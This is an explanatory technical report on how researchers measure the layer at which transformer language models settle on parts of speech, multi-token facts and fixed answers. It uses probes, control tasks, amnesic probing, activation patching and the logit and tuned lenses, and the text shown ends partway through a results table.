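# The layer at which transformer language models settle parts of speech, multi-token facts and fixed answers

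## What it means for a model to settle on a prediction at a layer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, which are blocks of computation that run one after another. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, showed in *interpreting GPT* that the model's eventual prediction is often visible in the intermediate results, many layers before the end. At which layer does a prediction become fixed, and is it the same layer for a grammatical word like "the", the name of a city and the letter that answers an exam question? Published layer numbers are easy to misread because "fixed" can mean several things, and the numbers depend on which meaning is used.

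### From a prompt to the next token

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) uses the example prompt "The Statue of Liberty is located in", with "New York City" as the expected continuation. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, mostly words or fragments of words. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Suppose each of the seven words in the prompt is one token.

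The model looks up a vector for each token, which in this GPT-2 is a list of 1,600 numbers. Each of the 48 layers takes in seven vectors, one per token, and outputs seven. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps within each layer. Attention first lets each position draw in information from the hidden states at its own and earlier positions. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

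Attention at each position can use only that position and earlier ones, so the hidden state at "Statue" can contain nothing about "Liberty". Only the last position, "in", can draw on the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes in its background section, and the next-token prediction comes from there. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state at "in" into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the model predicts correctly, "New" gets the highest probability. The hidden state at "in" started as just the model's stored vector for that word, so the layers added everything in it that points to New York.

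"New" is only the first piece of the answer. The model appends it to the prompt and makes a second pass through the layers to predict "York" from the position of "New", then a third to predict "City". (Real systems store the intermediate results for the old positions instead of recomputing them, but the new position still goes through every layer.) Asking at which layer the model settles on "New York City" therefore means asking three questions, one for each pass. Attention at the position of "New" can read what the first pass computed at "in", but each layer can read only what earlier layers produced there. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that in a transformer a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the written token.

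### Why there is anything to read before the last layer

Write h_l for the hidden state after layer l, and f_l for everything that layer l computes, attention and feed-forward network together. Then

h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1))

(The notation leaves out that f_l also reads the hidden states at earlier positions.) A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives; it adds something to it. The running sum at a position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, unroll the formula down to the input. For a model with L layers this gives

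h_L = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + … + f_L(h_(L−1))

The state after layer 20 of a 32-layer model is the final state without the terms added by the last twelve layers. It has the same length as the final state, so the unembedding can be applied to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the simplest readout as setting the missing terms to zero and applying the model's own last steps to that state. This gives a probability for every possible next token, as if the model stopped at that layer.

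A token's score is the dot product of the hidden state and that token's column in the unembedding. Leaving aside a rescaling step just before the unembedding, each layer therefore adds a positive or negative amount to the score of every token in the vocabulary. For example, if "the" leads "New" by 2 points after layer 20 of 32, and the remaining twelve layers add 5 points to "New" and 1 to "the", then "New" wins by 2. Whether a lead at layer 20 holds depends on what the later layers compute. A standard transformer runs every layer for every token, and nothing in it marks the point after which the lead will no longer change.

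Addition alone does not guarantee that the partial sums make sense as predictions. As *interpreting GPT* points out, a model could compute exactly the same function as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, which would make the intermediate readouts gibberish. The post offers two reasons why trained models tend not to do this. Adding makes it easy for a layer to leave most of the vector unchanged, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. This explanation is plausible but fits the evidence only in part. It suggests that the readouts should look like the input at first and gradually turn into the output, but in GPT-2 the input token mostly drops out of the readout after the first layer. Belrose and colleagues also found that the way a model encodes information drifts from layer to layer, in some models so far that the simple readout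 fails. To correct for this, their tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer.

### Three kinds of prediction

Gupta and colleagues follow three kinds of prediction through the layers. These kinds are useful to compare because they differ in what a correct prediction requires.

The first kind of prediction is the next token in ordinary text, sorted by part of speech. After "Today is a sunny", the model predicts "day", a noun. Elsewhere it predicts a determiner such as "the", or a comma. The second kind is a fact whose answer takes several tokens, such as the city where the Statue of Liberty stands. The model has to produce "New" before "York" and "City" appear in the text, and "New" could just as well begin "New Orleans". The third kind is an answer from a fixed list, such as A, B, C or D for a multiple-choice question, or "positive" or "negative" for the sentiment of a film review.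 The model has to restrict itself to the permitted labels and choose among them. These steps are separable, and there is no reason to expect both to happen at the same layer.

"Part of speech" can also refer to either the word the model has just read or the word it is about to predict. At "sunny", the word just read is an adjective and the word to be predicted is a noun. Both categories can be read from the same hidden state, but a classifier trained for one will give wrong answers for the other. The category of the word already read is usually easier to determine, because the token itself reveals much of it. The model still needs some context before it can classify a word like "watch", which is a noun after "she wore a" and a verb after "they".

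Settling on the next word's part of speech is also different from settling on the word itself. If the readout moves from "morning" to "afternoon" to "day" between layers 12 and 20, the word changes twice but is always a noun. The early readouts in *interpreting GPT* often have the right part of speech but the wrong word. Gupta and colleagues use a program to label the model's final prediction as a noun or a determiner, then record how early that particular word rises in the readout. Their layer numbers therefore measure when specific nouns become readable, not when it becomes clear that a noun will follow.

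### Present, readable, in control

"The model has settled on New York by layer 18" can make three different claims.

Settling on a prediction at a layer can mean that the information can be recovered from the hidden state there. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label. Barez and colleagues stress that little follows from a probe's success. The state may contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, or the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the label, as word frequency correlates with part of speech.

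Settling can also mean that the answer is readable, so that a readout at this layer already ranks the model's final prediction first. This is a narrower claim, because the answer must be in a form that the unembedding can use. It still describes the vector and not what the model does with it, since layer 19, for example, does not take the readout of layer 18 as input.

The strongest claim is that the hidden state controls the output. Researchers test this by replacing the hidden state with one from a different prompt and checking whether the output changes to match that prompt, a method known as activation patching.

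These measures can point to widely different layers, as an invented example shows. A model with 32 layers reads the Statue of Liberty prompt, which ends in "in". After layer 9, a probe trained to name the city from the hidden state at "in" answers "New York", and it is right for 95 percent of similar prompts. The readout at the same layer ranks "the" first. A researcher then runs "The Eiffel Tower is located in", saves the hidden state at "in" after layer 9, and substitutes it for the one in the Statue of Liberty run. The output is still "New", because attention in the later layers retrieves the city again from the position of "Liberty". The same swap after layer 18 produces "Paris". In the original Statue of Liberty run, however, the readout at layer 18 still ranks "the" first, and "New" takes first place only at layer 24, where it stays.

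The answer is present at layer 9, controlled by the state at layer 18 and readable at layer 24, and a paper could report any of these as the layer at which the model settles. The order can also differ between prompts. If the right continuation were "the", the readout would look correct from the first layers on, but only because it shows "the" for nearly every prompt. The swap would also succeed if the state after layer 18 held only "Eiffel Tower" and the model looked up the city later, so a successful swap does not show that the model has already worked out the answer.

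Real models show gaps of this kind. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, represents its conversation partner's expertise, which the model has to infer from the partner's writing. Probes distinguished four levels of expertise best at layer 8, where their accuracy was 0.79 (guessing would give 0.25), and did little better than guessing by layer 40. They then took pairs of dialogues that differed in one speaker's expertise and injected the difference between their hidden states at various layers. On a scale where 1 means the injected difference reaches the last layer in full, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40.

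The early result is the more convincing of the two. Later injections pass through fewer layers that can dilute them, so the design itself produces some of the rise. The experiment also measured the effect with a probe near the top of the stack, where probes for this attribute barely beat guessing. However, a check that used no probe, comparing final-layer states with and without the injection, found the rise in roughly the same range, levelling off by layer 32. All of these results come from one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, and they concern a partner's expertise rather than the parts of speech, facts and fixed answers this report covers.

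*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could read the nesting depth early on in two-layer transformers trained on sequences of brackets, but erasing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the reverse in image models that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer states, yet swapping those states flipped the model's answer. A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that a layer has no effect on the answer.

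### What depends on the layer number

Anyone who wants to monitor or edit a model through its hidden states has to pick a layer. For monitoring, a layer where the information is present may be enough, though this leads to alarms over things the model never acts on. Editing requires a layer where changing the information changes the output. In the invented model above, an edit to the last position after layer 9 would have no effect, however well the probe performs there. Okamoto and Sarti similarly recommend steering Llama-3.3-70B in the second half of the network rather than at the most readable layer.

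Stopping early to save computation depends on being able to read the model's prediction at an intermediate layer. If the top token at layer 24 of 32 is already the final one, the model could in principle have stopped there for that token, but it is hard to know this without running the remaining eight layers.

The number of layers also limits how many dependent steps a model can complete before it writes the next token, because layers run one after another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measure this limit by the longest chain of elementary operations between one written token and the next. For a transformer with L layers, hidden states of D numbers and a text of T tokens, the chain grows in proportion to L(log T + log D). The logarithms arise because a machine can compute sums by adding pairs in parallel. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate an upper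 bound of 11,662 operations at the maximum text length. To solve a problem that needs a longer chain, the model must write down intermediate results, which a person or another program can check.

This limit has changed less than other measures of model size. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that across open-weight models a closely related measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who says the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The layer at which an answer becomes readable shows how much of the available depth the model used to reach it. If the model's own unembedding yields "New" after layer 24 of 32, 24 layers of sequential computation were enough to produce that token.

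## Trained classifiers: where the part of speech of a word can be read

Part of speech is a convenient property to look for inside a model, because linguists have already labelled large collections of text word by word. To train a probe on one layer, a researcher runs such a collection through the model without changing the model's weights and saves the hidden state at every word after that layer. If a word consists of several tokens, a common choice is to keep the state at the first one. The probe then learns to map each saved vector h to the label of its word. A linear probe computes

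scores = W h + b

with one row of W for each part of speech, and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts only W and b. The researcher tests the probe on sentences that were not in its training data, then trains a fresh probe for the next layer.

A probe's accuracy means little without the accuracy of guessing for comparison. In the English text used in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), the most common of twelve coarse part-of-speech labels covers 31.8 percent of the words, so a probe could reach that score by always choosing it. A linear probe on the last layer of BERT-base, a 12-layer model, reached 92.3 percent. Much of this accuracy could come from the words themselves, since "the", for example, is a determiner in nearly every sentence. Studies disagree about which layer holds the part of speech largely because they account for the effect of word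 identity differently.

### The order of tasks in BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is trained to fill in some words of a text that have been replaced with a special mask token, rather than to continue the text. Its attention runs in both directions, so the hidden state at "watch" can draw on the words after it as well as those before.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT's layers follow the order of steps in older language software, which first tagged words, then parsed sentences, then worked out meaning. They used edge probing, which puts different tasks into one format. The probe receives BERT's vectors for one or two stretches of text and must produce a label. For part of speech, it receives the vector for a single token. For coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing), it receives the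 vectors for two stretches. The probe has no other input, so any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from those vectors.

Their first measure lets the probe read all layers at once. Its input for token i is a weighted sum

h_i = γ (s_0 h_i^(0) + s_1 h_i^(1) + … + s_L h_i^(L))

where h_i^(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and layer 0 is the embedding, the stored vector for the token before any context enters. The factor γ sets the overall scale. The weights s_l are positive and add up to one, and training sets them together with the rest of the probe. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

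C = Σ l · s_l (summed over l = 0 to L)

The second measure, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. The first probe, P_0, gets only the embedding, P_1 gets the embedding and layer 1, and so on up to P_L. Each added layer brings a gain

Δ_l = Score(P_l) − Score(P_(l−1))

and the expected layer averages the layer numbers in proportion to the gains:

E = Σ l · Δ_l / Σ Δ_l (both summed over l = 1 to L)

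Suppose that a model with four layers gives these invented scores for part of speech:

| Layer | Cumulative score | Gain | Layer × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | | |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gains add up to 0.07 and the last column to 0.11, so the expected layer is 0.11 / 0.07, or about 1.6. This average covers only 7 percent of words. It leaves out the 89 percent that the probe labels correctly from the embedding alone and the 4 percent that it never gets right. Counting the words labelled correctly at layer 0 would lower the average to 0.11 / 0.96, or about 0.1. The centre of gravity can differ from both averages. With mixing weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for layers 0 to 4, it would be 2.5.

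In the 24-layer BERT-large, both measures gave the same order: part of speech first, then constituents (phrases such as "the old house"), dependencies (which word is the subject or object of which), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The 12-layer BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at roughly the same relative depth as in BERT-large.

For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7 of 24, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow statistics, which are enough to guess many cases. They observe that the highest weights tend to fall on or just after the last layers that improve the score. The mixing weights are therefore a better guide to where the model finishes resolving hard cases than to where a typical word's part of speech becomes readable.

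Tenney and colleagues found that 89 percent of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, before any transformer layer. The layers make a visible difference only in ambiguous sentences. One example, in the lower-case text that this BERT reads, begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". Probes on the early layers of BERT-base label "today" as a common noun and a date. Later probes label it as a proper noun, because "china today" is the name of a broadcaster here. The entity label then changes to organisation and the semantic role to the agent of "blacked out".

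Individual sentences do not always follow the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the label for "toronto" changes from a place to an organisation (the sports team) only after the semantic-role probe has identified it as the thing that was "smoked". Tenney and colleagues call their work exploratory and warn that a pattern their probes miss may still be present in the model.

### Tags that come and go

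The cumulative probes can use all earlier layers, so they cannot show whether a later layer makes a tag harder to read. For *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) therefore also trained probes on single layers of two 12-layer models, the Dutch BERTje and a multilingual BERT. For part of speech, accuracy and mixing weights were highest in layers 5 to 9, and the multilingual model's weights peaked earlier than BERTje's.

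For each of the two models, 13 probes, one for each layer including layer 0, produced 26 sets of predictions in total for the same Dutch Wikipedia text. All 26 probes were right on 85 percent of the words, so the differences between layers come entirely from the other 1,720.

On those words, scores for closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, rose over about the first six layers and then mostly held. Most open classes became harder to identify in later layers, most clearly adjectives and adverbs, while verbs kept improving for longer. (The comparison omits six tags with low and erratic scores, among them prepositions and coordinating conjunctions.) De Vries and colleagues suggest that the last layers have to turn general information back into particular words, which depends more on what distinguishes one adjective from another than on both being adjectives. Their experiments do not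 test this explanation, but it is consistent with the decline being mostly in the classes with the most words.

The tag of a single word can also become unreadable and then readable again at later layers. In one sentence, the Dutch word "maar" is a conjunction meaning "but", and the BERTje probes classify it as an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10 and as a conjunction elsewhere. The tag counts as available at layer 0 of 12 if the measure is the first correct layer, but only at layer 11 if the measure is the layer from which the answer stays correct. An average accuracy curve hides this, because other words may become readable at the same layers where "maar" becomes unreadable.

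### Accuracy above a control task

A probe that recognises a word from its vector can memorise the word's usual tag and score well even if the model has computed nothing about grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this memorisation with a control task that assigns a random tag to every distinct word in the vocabulary. If "watch" is assigned the tag "pronoun", it is labelled a pronoun wherever it occurs. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

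Suppose a probe at layer 1 of a 12-layer model scores 0.94 on real tags and 0.88 on random ones, and a probe at layer 8 scores 0.96 and 0.70. Accuracy on real tags is nearly the same at both layers, and a search for the first layer above 0.90 would choose layer 1. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 0.06 at layer 1 and 0.26 at layer 8, so a search for the first layer with selectivity above 0.20 would reject layer 1. Hewitt and Liang found this pattern in ELMo, an older, non-transformer language model with two layers. Tagging accuracy was slightly higher at the first layer, but selectivity was substantially higher at the second. They concluded that it is an open question which of the two layers represents part of speech better.

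Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tagged parts of speech about as accurately as probes with a hidden layer of their own, and were more selective.

In transformers, too, part of speech appears deeper when measured by selectivity than by raw accuracy. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, tested seven models on Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin. The models have 10 to 24 layers and, like BERT, fill in masked words. Raw accuracy was high, but selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle, levelled off in the deeper layers and dropped slightly at the end. Igbo was the exception, with selectivity that was not positive at every layer. The languages and models differ from those in the earlier work, so the measure alone does not explain the contrast with Tenney and colleagues.

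Selectivity can rise while accuracy on the real tags stays the same, if the word itself becomes harder to recognise, so a rise does not necessarily mean that the model is working out more grammar. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to name the input token from its hidden state, and reports high accuracy in the earliest layers, a low point at mid-depth, a partial recovery later and another decline near the end. A selectivity curve that climbs towards the middle layers could therefore partly reflect the loss of word identity. Plotting the two accuracies behind selectivity separately would show how much.

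Other researchers object to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in a control task. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike the task it is supposed to match. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. It scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a hidden state cannot contain what the control task needs. That assumption is weak because the hidden state does contain the word's identity, which is all that the random tags depend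 on.

### Models that predict the next word

A left-to-right model processes each word without the words that follow it, so context can correct fewer tags than in BERT. This might make the differences between layers smaller.

The differences are small in Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) studied this model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates each hidden state of 4,096 numbers into a list of 131,072 numbers, almost all of them zero. Researchers hope that each entry in this list, called a latent, stands for something a person can interpret. Bondielli and colleagues trained linear probes on the latents to separate each of 17 parts of speech from all the others.

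Most of their analysis uses layer 30 of 32, but they repeated the probing across the layers. The scores were nearly flat, with a slight dip in the last few. They also trained a classifier at each of layers 2, 15 and 30 to choose among all 17 tags, using only a few hundred selected latents. Accuracy was 0.87, 0.88 and 0.87. The average score across tags, which counts rare tags as much as common ones, rose a little, from 0.77 to 0.79 to 0.81. The accuracy of probes on the hidden states, without the autoencoder, rose from 0.88 at the embedding to 0.92 at layer 30.

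Memorising words does not explain all of the classifier's accuracy, which was 0.88 with the real tags but fell to 0.54 when each word was assigned a random tag. However, the layer-by-layer results are raw scores without this control. A flat curve of raw scores is compatible with the peak in selectivity that Aduah and Meyer report in deep layers, so the two results do not establish whether left-to-right models differ from masked ones.

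The tag remains about as easy to recover across layers, but the latents that encode it change with depth. For each tag, Bondielli and colleagues counted how many of the most informative latents were needed for at least one to be active on 95 percent of the words with that tag. For prepositions and similar words, the number fell from 71 at layer 2 to 35 at layer 15 and 16 at layer 30. For proper nouns, it rose from 22 to 47 to 60 at the same layers. As the paper notes, the small groups for closed classes are not good evidence of an abstract category, because a few latents for particular words could cover a class that has only a few words.

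Further training can also shift the layer at which a word's part of speech is easiest to read. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, trained Llama-3-8B on additional text and probed nine layers for the distinction between nouns, verbs and adjectives. With ordinary text, probe accuracy changed from the original model's by −0.08 percentage points at the embedding, +0.33 at layer 16 and +1.52 at layer 32 of 32. These changes do not rank the original model's layers, but a comparison of layers may not hold exactly after further training.

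Probes also don't show a clear boundary in larger models. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes for part of speech and six other properties to look for two boundaries between groups of layers. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the 95 percent confidence intervals for these boundaries were 59 to 60 layers wide, or about three quarters of the network. The paper interprets this as a sign of a very gradual transition, but one would also expect such wide intervals if there were no boundary.

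### Removing the part of speech

These curves show where a probe can find the tag, but not whether the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues test this with amnesic probing, in which they delete the tag from BERT-base's hidden states and check whether the model still predicts the right words.

The researchers delete part-of-speech information in rounds. They first train a linear classifier to predict the part of speech from the hidden states, then project the states onto the classifier's null space, which removes the directions it relied on. They repeat this with a new classifier trained on the projected states, and stop when a classifier does at most one point better than always predicting the most common tag. For the twelve coarse tags at the last layer, this took 22 rounds and removed 264 directions from the 768-dimensional hidden states.

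Removing a third of the vector could lower accuracy whatever that third contained, so a control run removed the same number of random directions. With every word visible, BERT-base reproduced the right word 94.1 percent of the time. This fell to 89.7 percent after random removal and 61.9 percent after removal of the part of speech. When the researchers masked the word, so that BERT had to infer it from context, accuracy was 57.0 percent with nothing removed, 54.6 percent after random removal and 33.3 percent after removal of the part of speech. They also added the correct tags back to the altered states and retrained the output step, which fully restored accuracy. This suggests that the missing tag, rather than some other loss, caused most of the drop.

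Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with how much removing a property harmed word prediction. For example, probes detected with 85 percent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but deleting that information did not harm word prediction.

The damage also depended heavily on the kind of word. These are the percentages of masked words that BERT-base predicted correctly:

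| Masked word | Intact | Random directions removed | Part of speech removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 82.3 | 83.5 | 16.6 |
| Conjunction | 78.0 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| Preposition and similar | 73.8 | 72.2 | 37.9 |
| Verb | 46.7 | 44.9 | 35.0 |
| Noun | 42.9 | 38.9 | 34.3 |

Without the tag, BERT often put a content word where a function word belonged, such as "rotate" for "and" or "final" for "a". Its predictions of nouns worsened much less, likely in part because the topic of a sentence still helps predict a missing noun, while little besides grammar helps predict a missing "the".

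Elazar and colleagues then removed the tag at one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run normally. With visible words, word-prediction accuracy fell most at layer 11 of 12, by 41 percentage points relative to the random control, although probes could read the tag with more than 80 percent accuracy at every layer. At some layers, removing the tag improved word prediction. When the tag was removed at one of the first seven layers, later layers largely recovered it, with probe accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Recovery is probably easy when the word is visible, because later layers can derive the tag again from the remaining information about the word.

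The pattern was different for masked words, where removing the tag did the most harm around layer 3 and again at layer 12. After the tag was deleted at layer 2, probes on all later layers were 33 to 42 percent accurate, compared with 32 percent for always guessing the most common tag. A masked position has no word from which later layers could recover the tag.

Elazar and colleagues say the visible-word result partly contradicts the pipeline that Tenney and colleagues described, because the part of speech mattered most near the top of the model instead of near the bottom. The two findings are compatible if a classifier can read the tag in early layers and the model uses it in later ones. But the experiments used BERT models of different sizes. The deletion also removes only what a linear classifier can find, and it may remove information correlated with the tag. The number of deleted directions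 varies between conditions, so the sizes of the masked and unmasked effects are not comparable.

For left-to-right models the evidence is less direct. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, examined two open models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 points during training. They took the directions that a part-of-speech probe uses and calculated how strongly the model's prediction error responds to small changes along them. If π is the share of the total response that falls in k such directions of a d-dimensional hidden state, the measure is

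log2 (π / (k/d))

A value of 1 means twice the share that random directions would get. The final result is this value minus the same quantity for a probe trained on random tags. For part of speech in Pythia-1B, the result peaked within roughly the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, then declined but stayed above zero. Probe performance usually kept rising over training. So the directions that carry the tag still affect the finished model's predictions, but probe performance is a poor guide to how much. The measure concerns very small changes, and the study did not test which words the model would produce if the tag were deleted.

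*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports a similar result for sentence structure. Probes' accuracy in recovering grammatical structure from a model's hidden states did not explain how well the model did on targeted tests of syntax.

### The word read and the word predicted

Except for the masked condition in *Amnesic Probing*, the part-of-speech probes here label the word the model has just read.

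A researcher could instead train the probe on the tag of the next word. High accuracy would then be hard to interpret, because the current word alone is a good clue to the next word's tag. After "a", for example, a noun or an adjective is a good guess. The probe's accuracy would be evidence about the model's prediction only if it beat a baseline that uses just the current word.

The masked words in BERT come closest to a prediction, because the model has yet to produce the word being tagged. Elazar and colleagues could read the coarse tag accurately at masked positions only towards the last of the 12 layers, whereas for visible words they could read it at every layer. An early layer found for visible words therefore does not show where a predicted word's category becomes readable. The masked result does not carry over directly to Llama or GPT-2, because BERT also sees the words after the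 gap.

Even a perfect probe for the next word's part of speech would predict only the category. Finding the layer at which a particular word becomes the top prediction, and whether this happens earlier for "the" than for "day", requires a score for every word in the vocabulary.

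## Reading a prediction at every layer with the logit lens and the tuned lens

Applying the unembedding to an intermediate hidden state gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does this directly, while the tuned lens first corrects the hidden state with a map trained for that layer.

### Leaving out the remaining layers

Let U be the unembedding and N the normalisation step just before it. With the residual sum split after layer l, the final scores of a model with L layers are

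scores = U N(h_l + f_(l+1)(h_l) + … + f_L(h_(L−1)))

The logit lens drops every term after h_l:

LogitLens(h_l) = U N(h_l)

A logit is a token's score before the softmax. After the last layer, there are no layers left to skip, so the logit lens gives the model's actual output. At earlier layers, the lens assumes that the remaining layers add nothing, and some researchers prefer it for that reason. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose it in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* because they wanted to know how close each hidden state already is to one that yields the answer directly, not what further processing would make of it.

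*interpreting GPT* applied the lens to the 48-layer GPT-2, mainly using a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The early guesses were usually wrong but often sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the readout gave "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor") before changing to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and later a comma, although the text continues with "billion". The readouts converge on the model's final prediction, whether or not that prediction is right.

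The post also tracked the rank of the model's final predicted token, where rank 1 is the highest score and rank 50,257 the lowest. In most cases this token was near the top by the middle layers, even if another token still ranked first.

Some predictions emerged much later. In one test, the text first explained what people sometimes mean by "plasma" and then went on with "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the word ranked poorly until the last few of the 48 layers. At the position where "plasma" first occurred, though, the word kept an unusually good rank in the readouts. So the model already held the information it needed at an earlier position, even though the readout at the last position didn't show it until the last few layers. The post covers only a handful of passages, so it can't establish how common such cases are.

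### Why early readouts can be poor

The logit lens works less well on many other models. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In an example from the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

One reason is that the logit lens arbitrarily sets the missing terms to zero. Suppose layers 21 to 32 of a model add 3 points to the score for "the" on every prompt. Earlier layers can then leave that score 3 points too low without harming the output, but the logit lens at layer 20 will show too low a score every time.

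Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of bias by averaging each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the readout and once for the final output. They compared the two averages using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models of very different sizes. A bias as large as the logit lens's can distort estimates of the layer at which a model settles on a token, because the model will seem to settle too early on tokens the lens overrates and too late on tokens it underrates.

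The other reason is that layers encode information differently. A few entries of the hidden state vary far more than the rest and are spread unevenly across layers. In the 36-layer Pythia-12B, two such entries appear around layer 4. Even without them, the statistical pattern of the hidden states drifts steadily with depth and often changes sharply at the last layer, and the unembedding fits only the pattern at the end.

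### A trained correction for each layer

The tuned lens addresses both problems with a matrix A_l and an offset b_l for each layer:

TunedLens(h_l) = U N(A_l h_l + b_l)

The offset approximates what the skipped layers add on average, and the matrix converts the encoding at layer l into the one used by the unembedding. Training does not change the model or its unembedding. A_l starts as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens and changes only where doing so brings its prediction closer to the model's final output.

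The training objective is the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution p to the readout q_l:

KL(p ‖ q_l) = Σ p(v) log2(p(v) / q_l(v)) (summed over all tokens v)

If the model's final output gives "day" a probability of 0.8 and "morning" 0.2, while the readout gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 × log2(1.6) + 0.2 × log2(0.4), or about 0.28 bits. The divergence doesn't depend on the true next word, so the tuned lens learns to show the word the model will predict, even if it is wrong.

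Reusing the model's unembedding also keeps the lens small. For the GPT-2 with hidden states of 1,600 numbers, A_l has about 2.6 million entries, whereas a new unembedding for that layer would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues report that training a new unembedding took much longer and often gave worse predictions.

The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens across the models tested, and had much less bias. A tuned lens can also work on a related model. One trained on LLaMA-13B was used on Vicuna-13B, a chat model made by further training LLaMA. Its predictions diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text more than those of a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

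Better predictions do not guarantee that the lens uses the same information as the model, so Belrose and colleagues tested whether it does. They first searched for the directions in the hidden state whose erasure most changed the lens's readout. To erase a direction, they set the state's component along it to its average value. They then erased the same directions in the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and little effect on the model.

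The second test checked whether the lens and the model respond in the same way to a change in the state. At each layer of the 12-layer Pythia-160M, the researchers took the ten most important directions and replaced the state's components along them with those from a random other text. They then compared the change in the lens's readout with the change in the model's final output. The two changes were somewhat better aligned for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. For both lenses, alignment was weaker at earlier layers, so the test gives less support to the early readings that a claim of early settling relies on.

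As with a successful activation patch, passing these tests does not show that the model has already arrived at its prediction at that layer.

### Both lenses on the same text

How much the choice of lens matters can be seen in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, ran both lenses on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table gives percentages of all tokens. (Balogh numbers the layers from 0 to 11; here they run from 1 to 12.)

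| Layer | Logit lens correct | Tuned lens correct | Tuned lens correct for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
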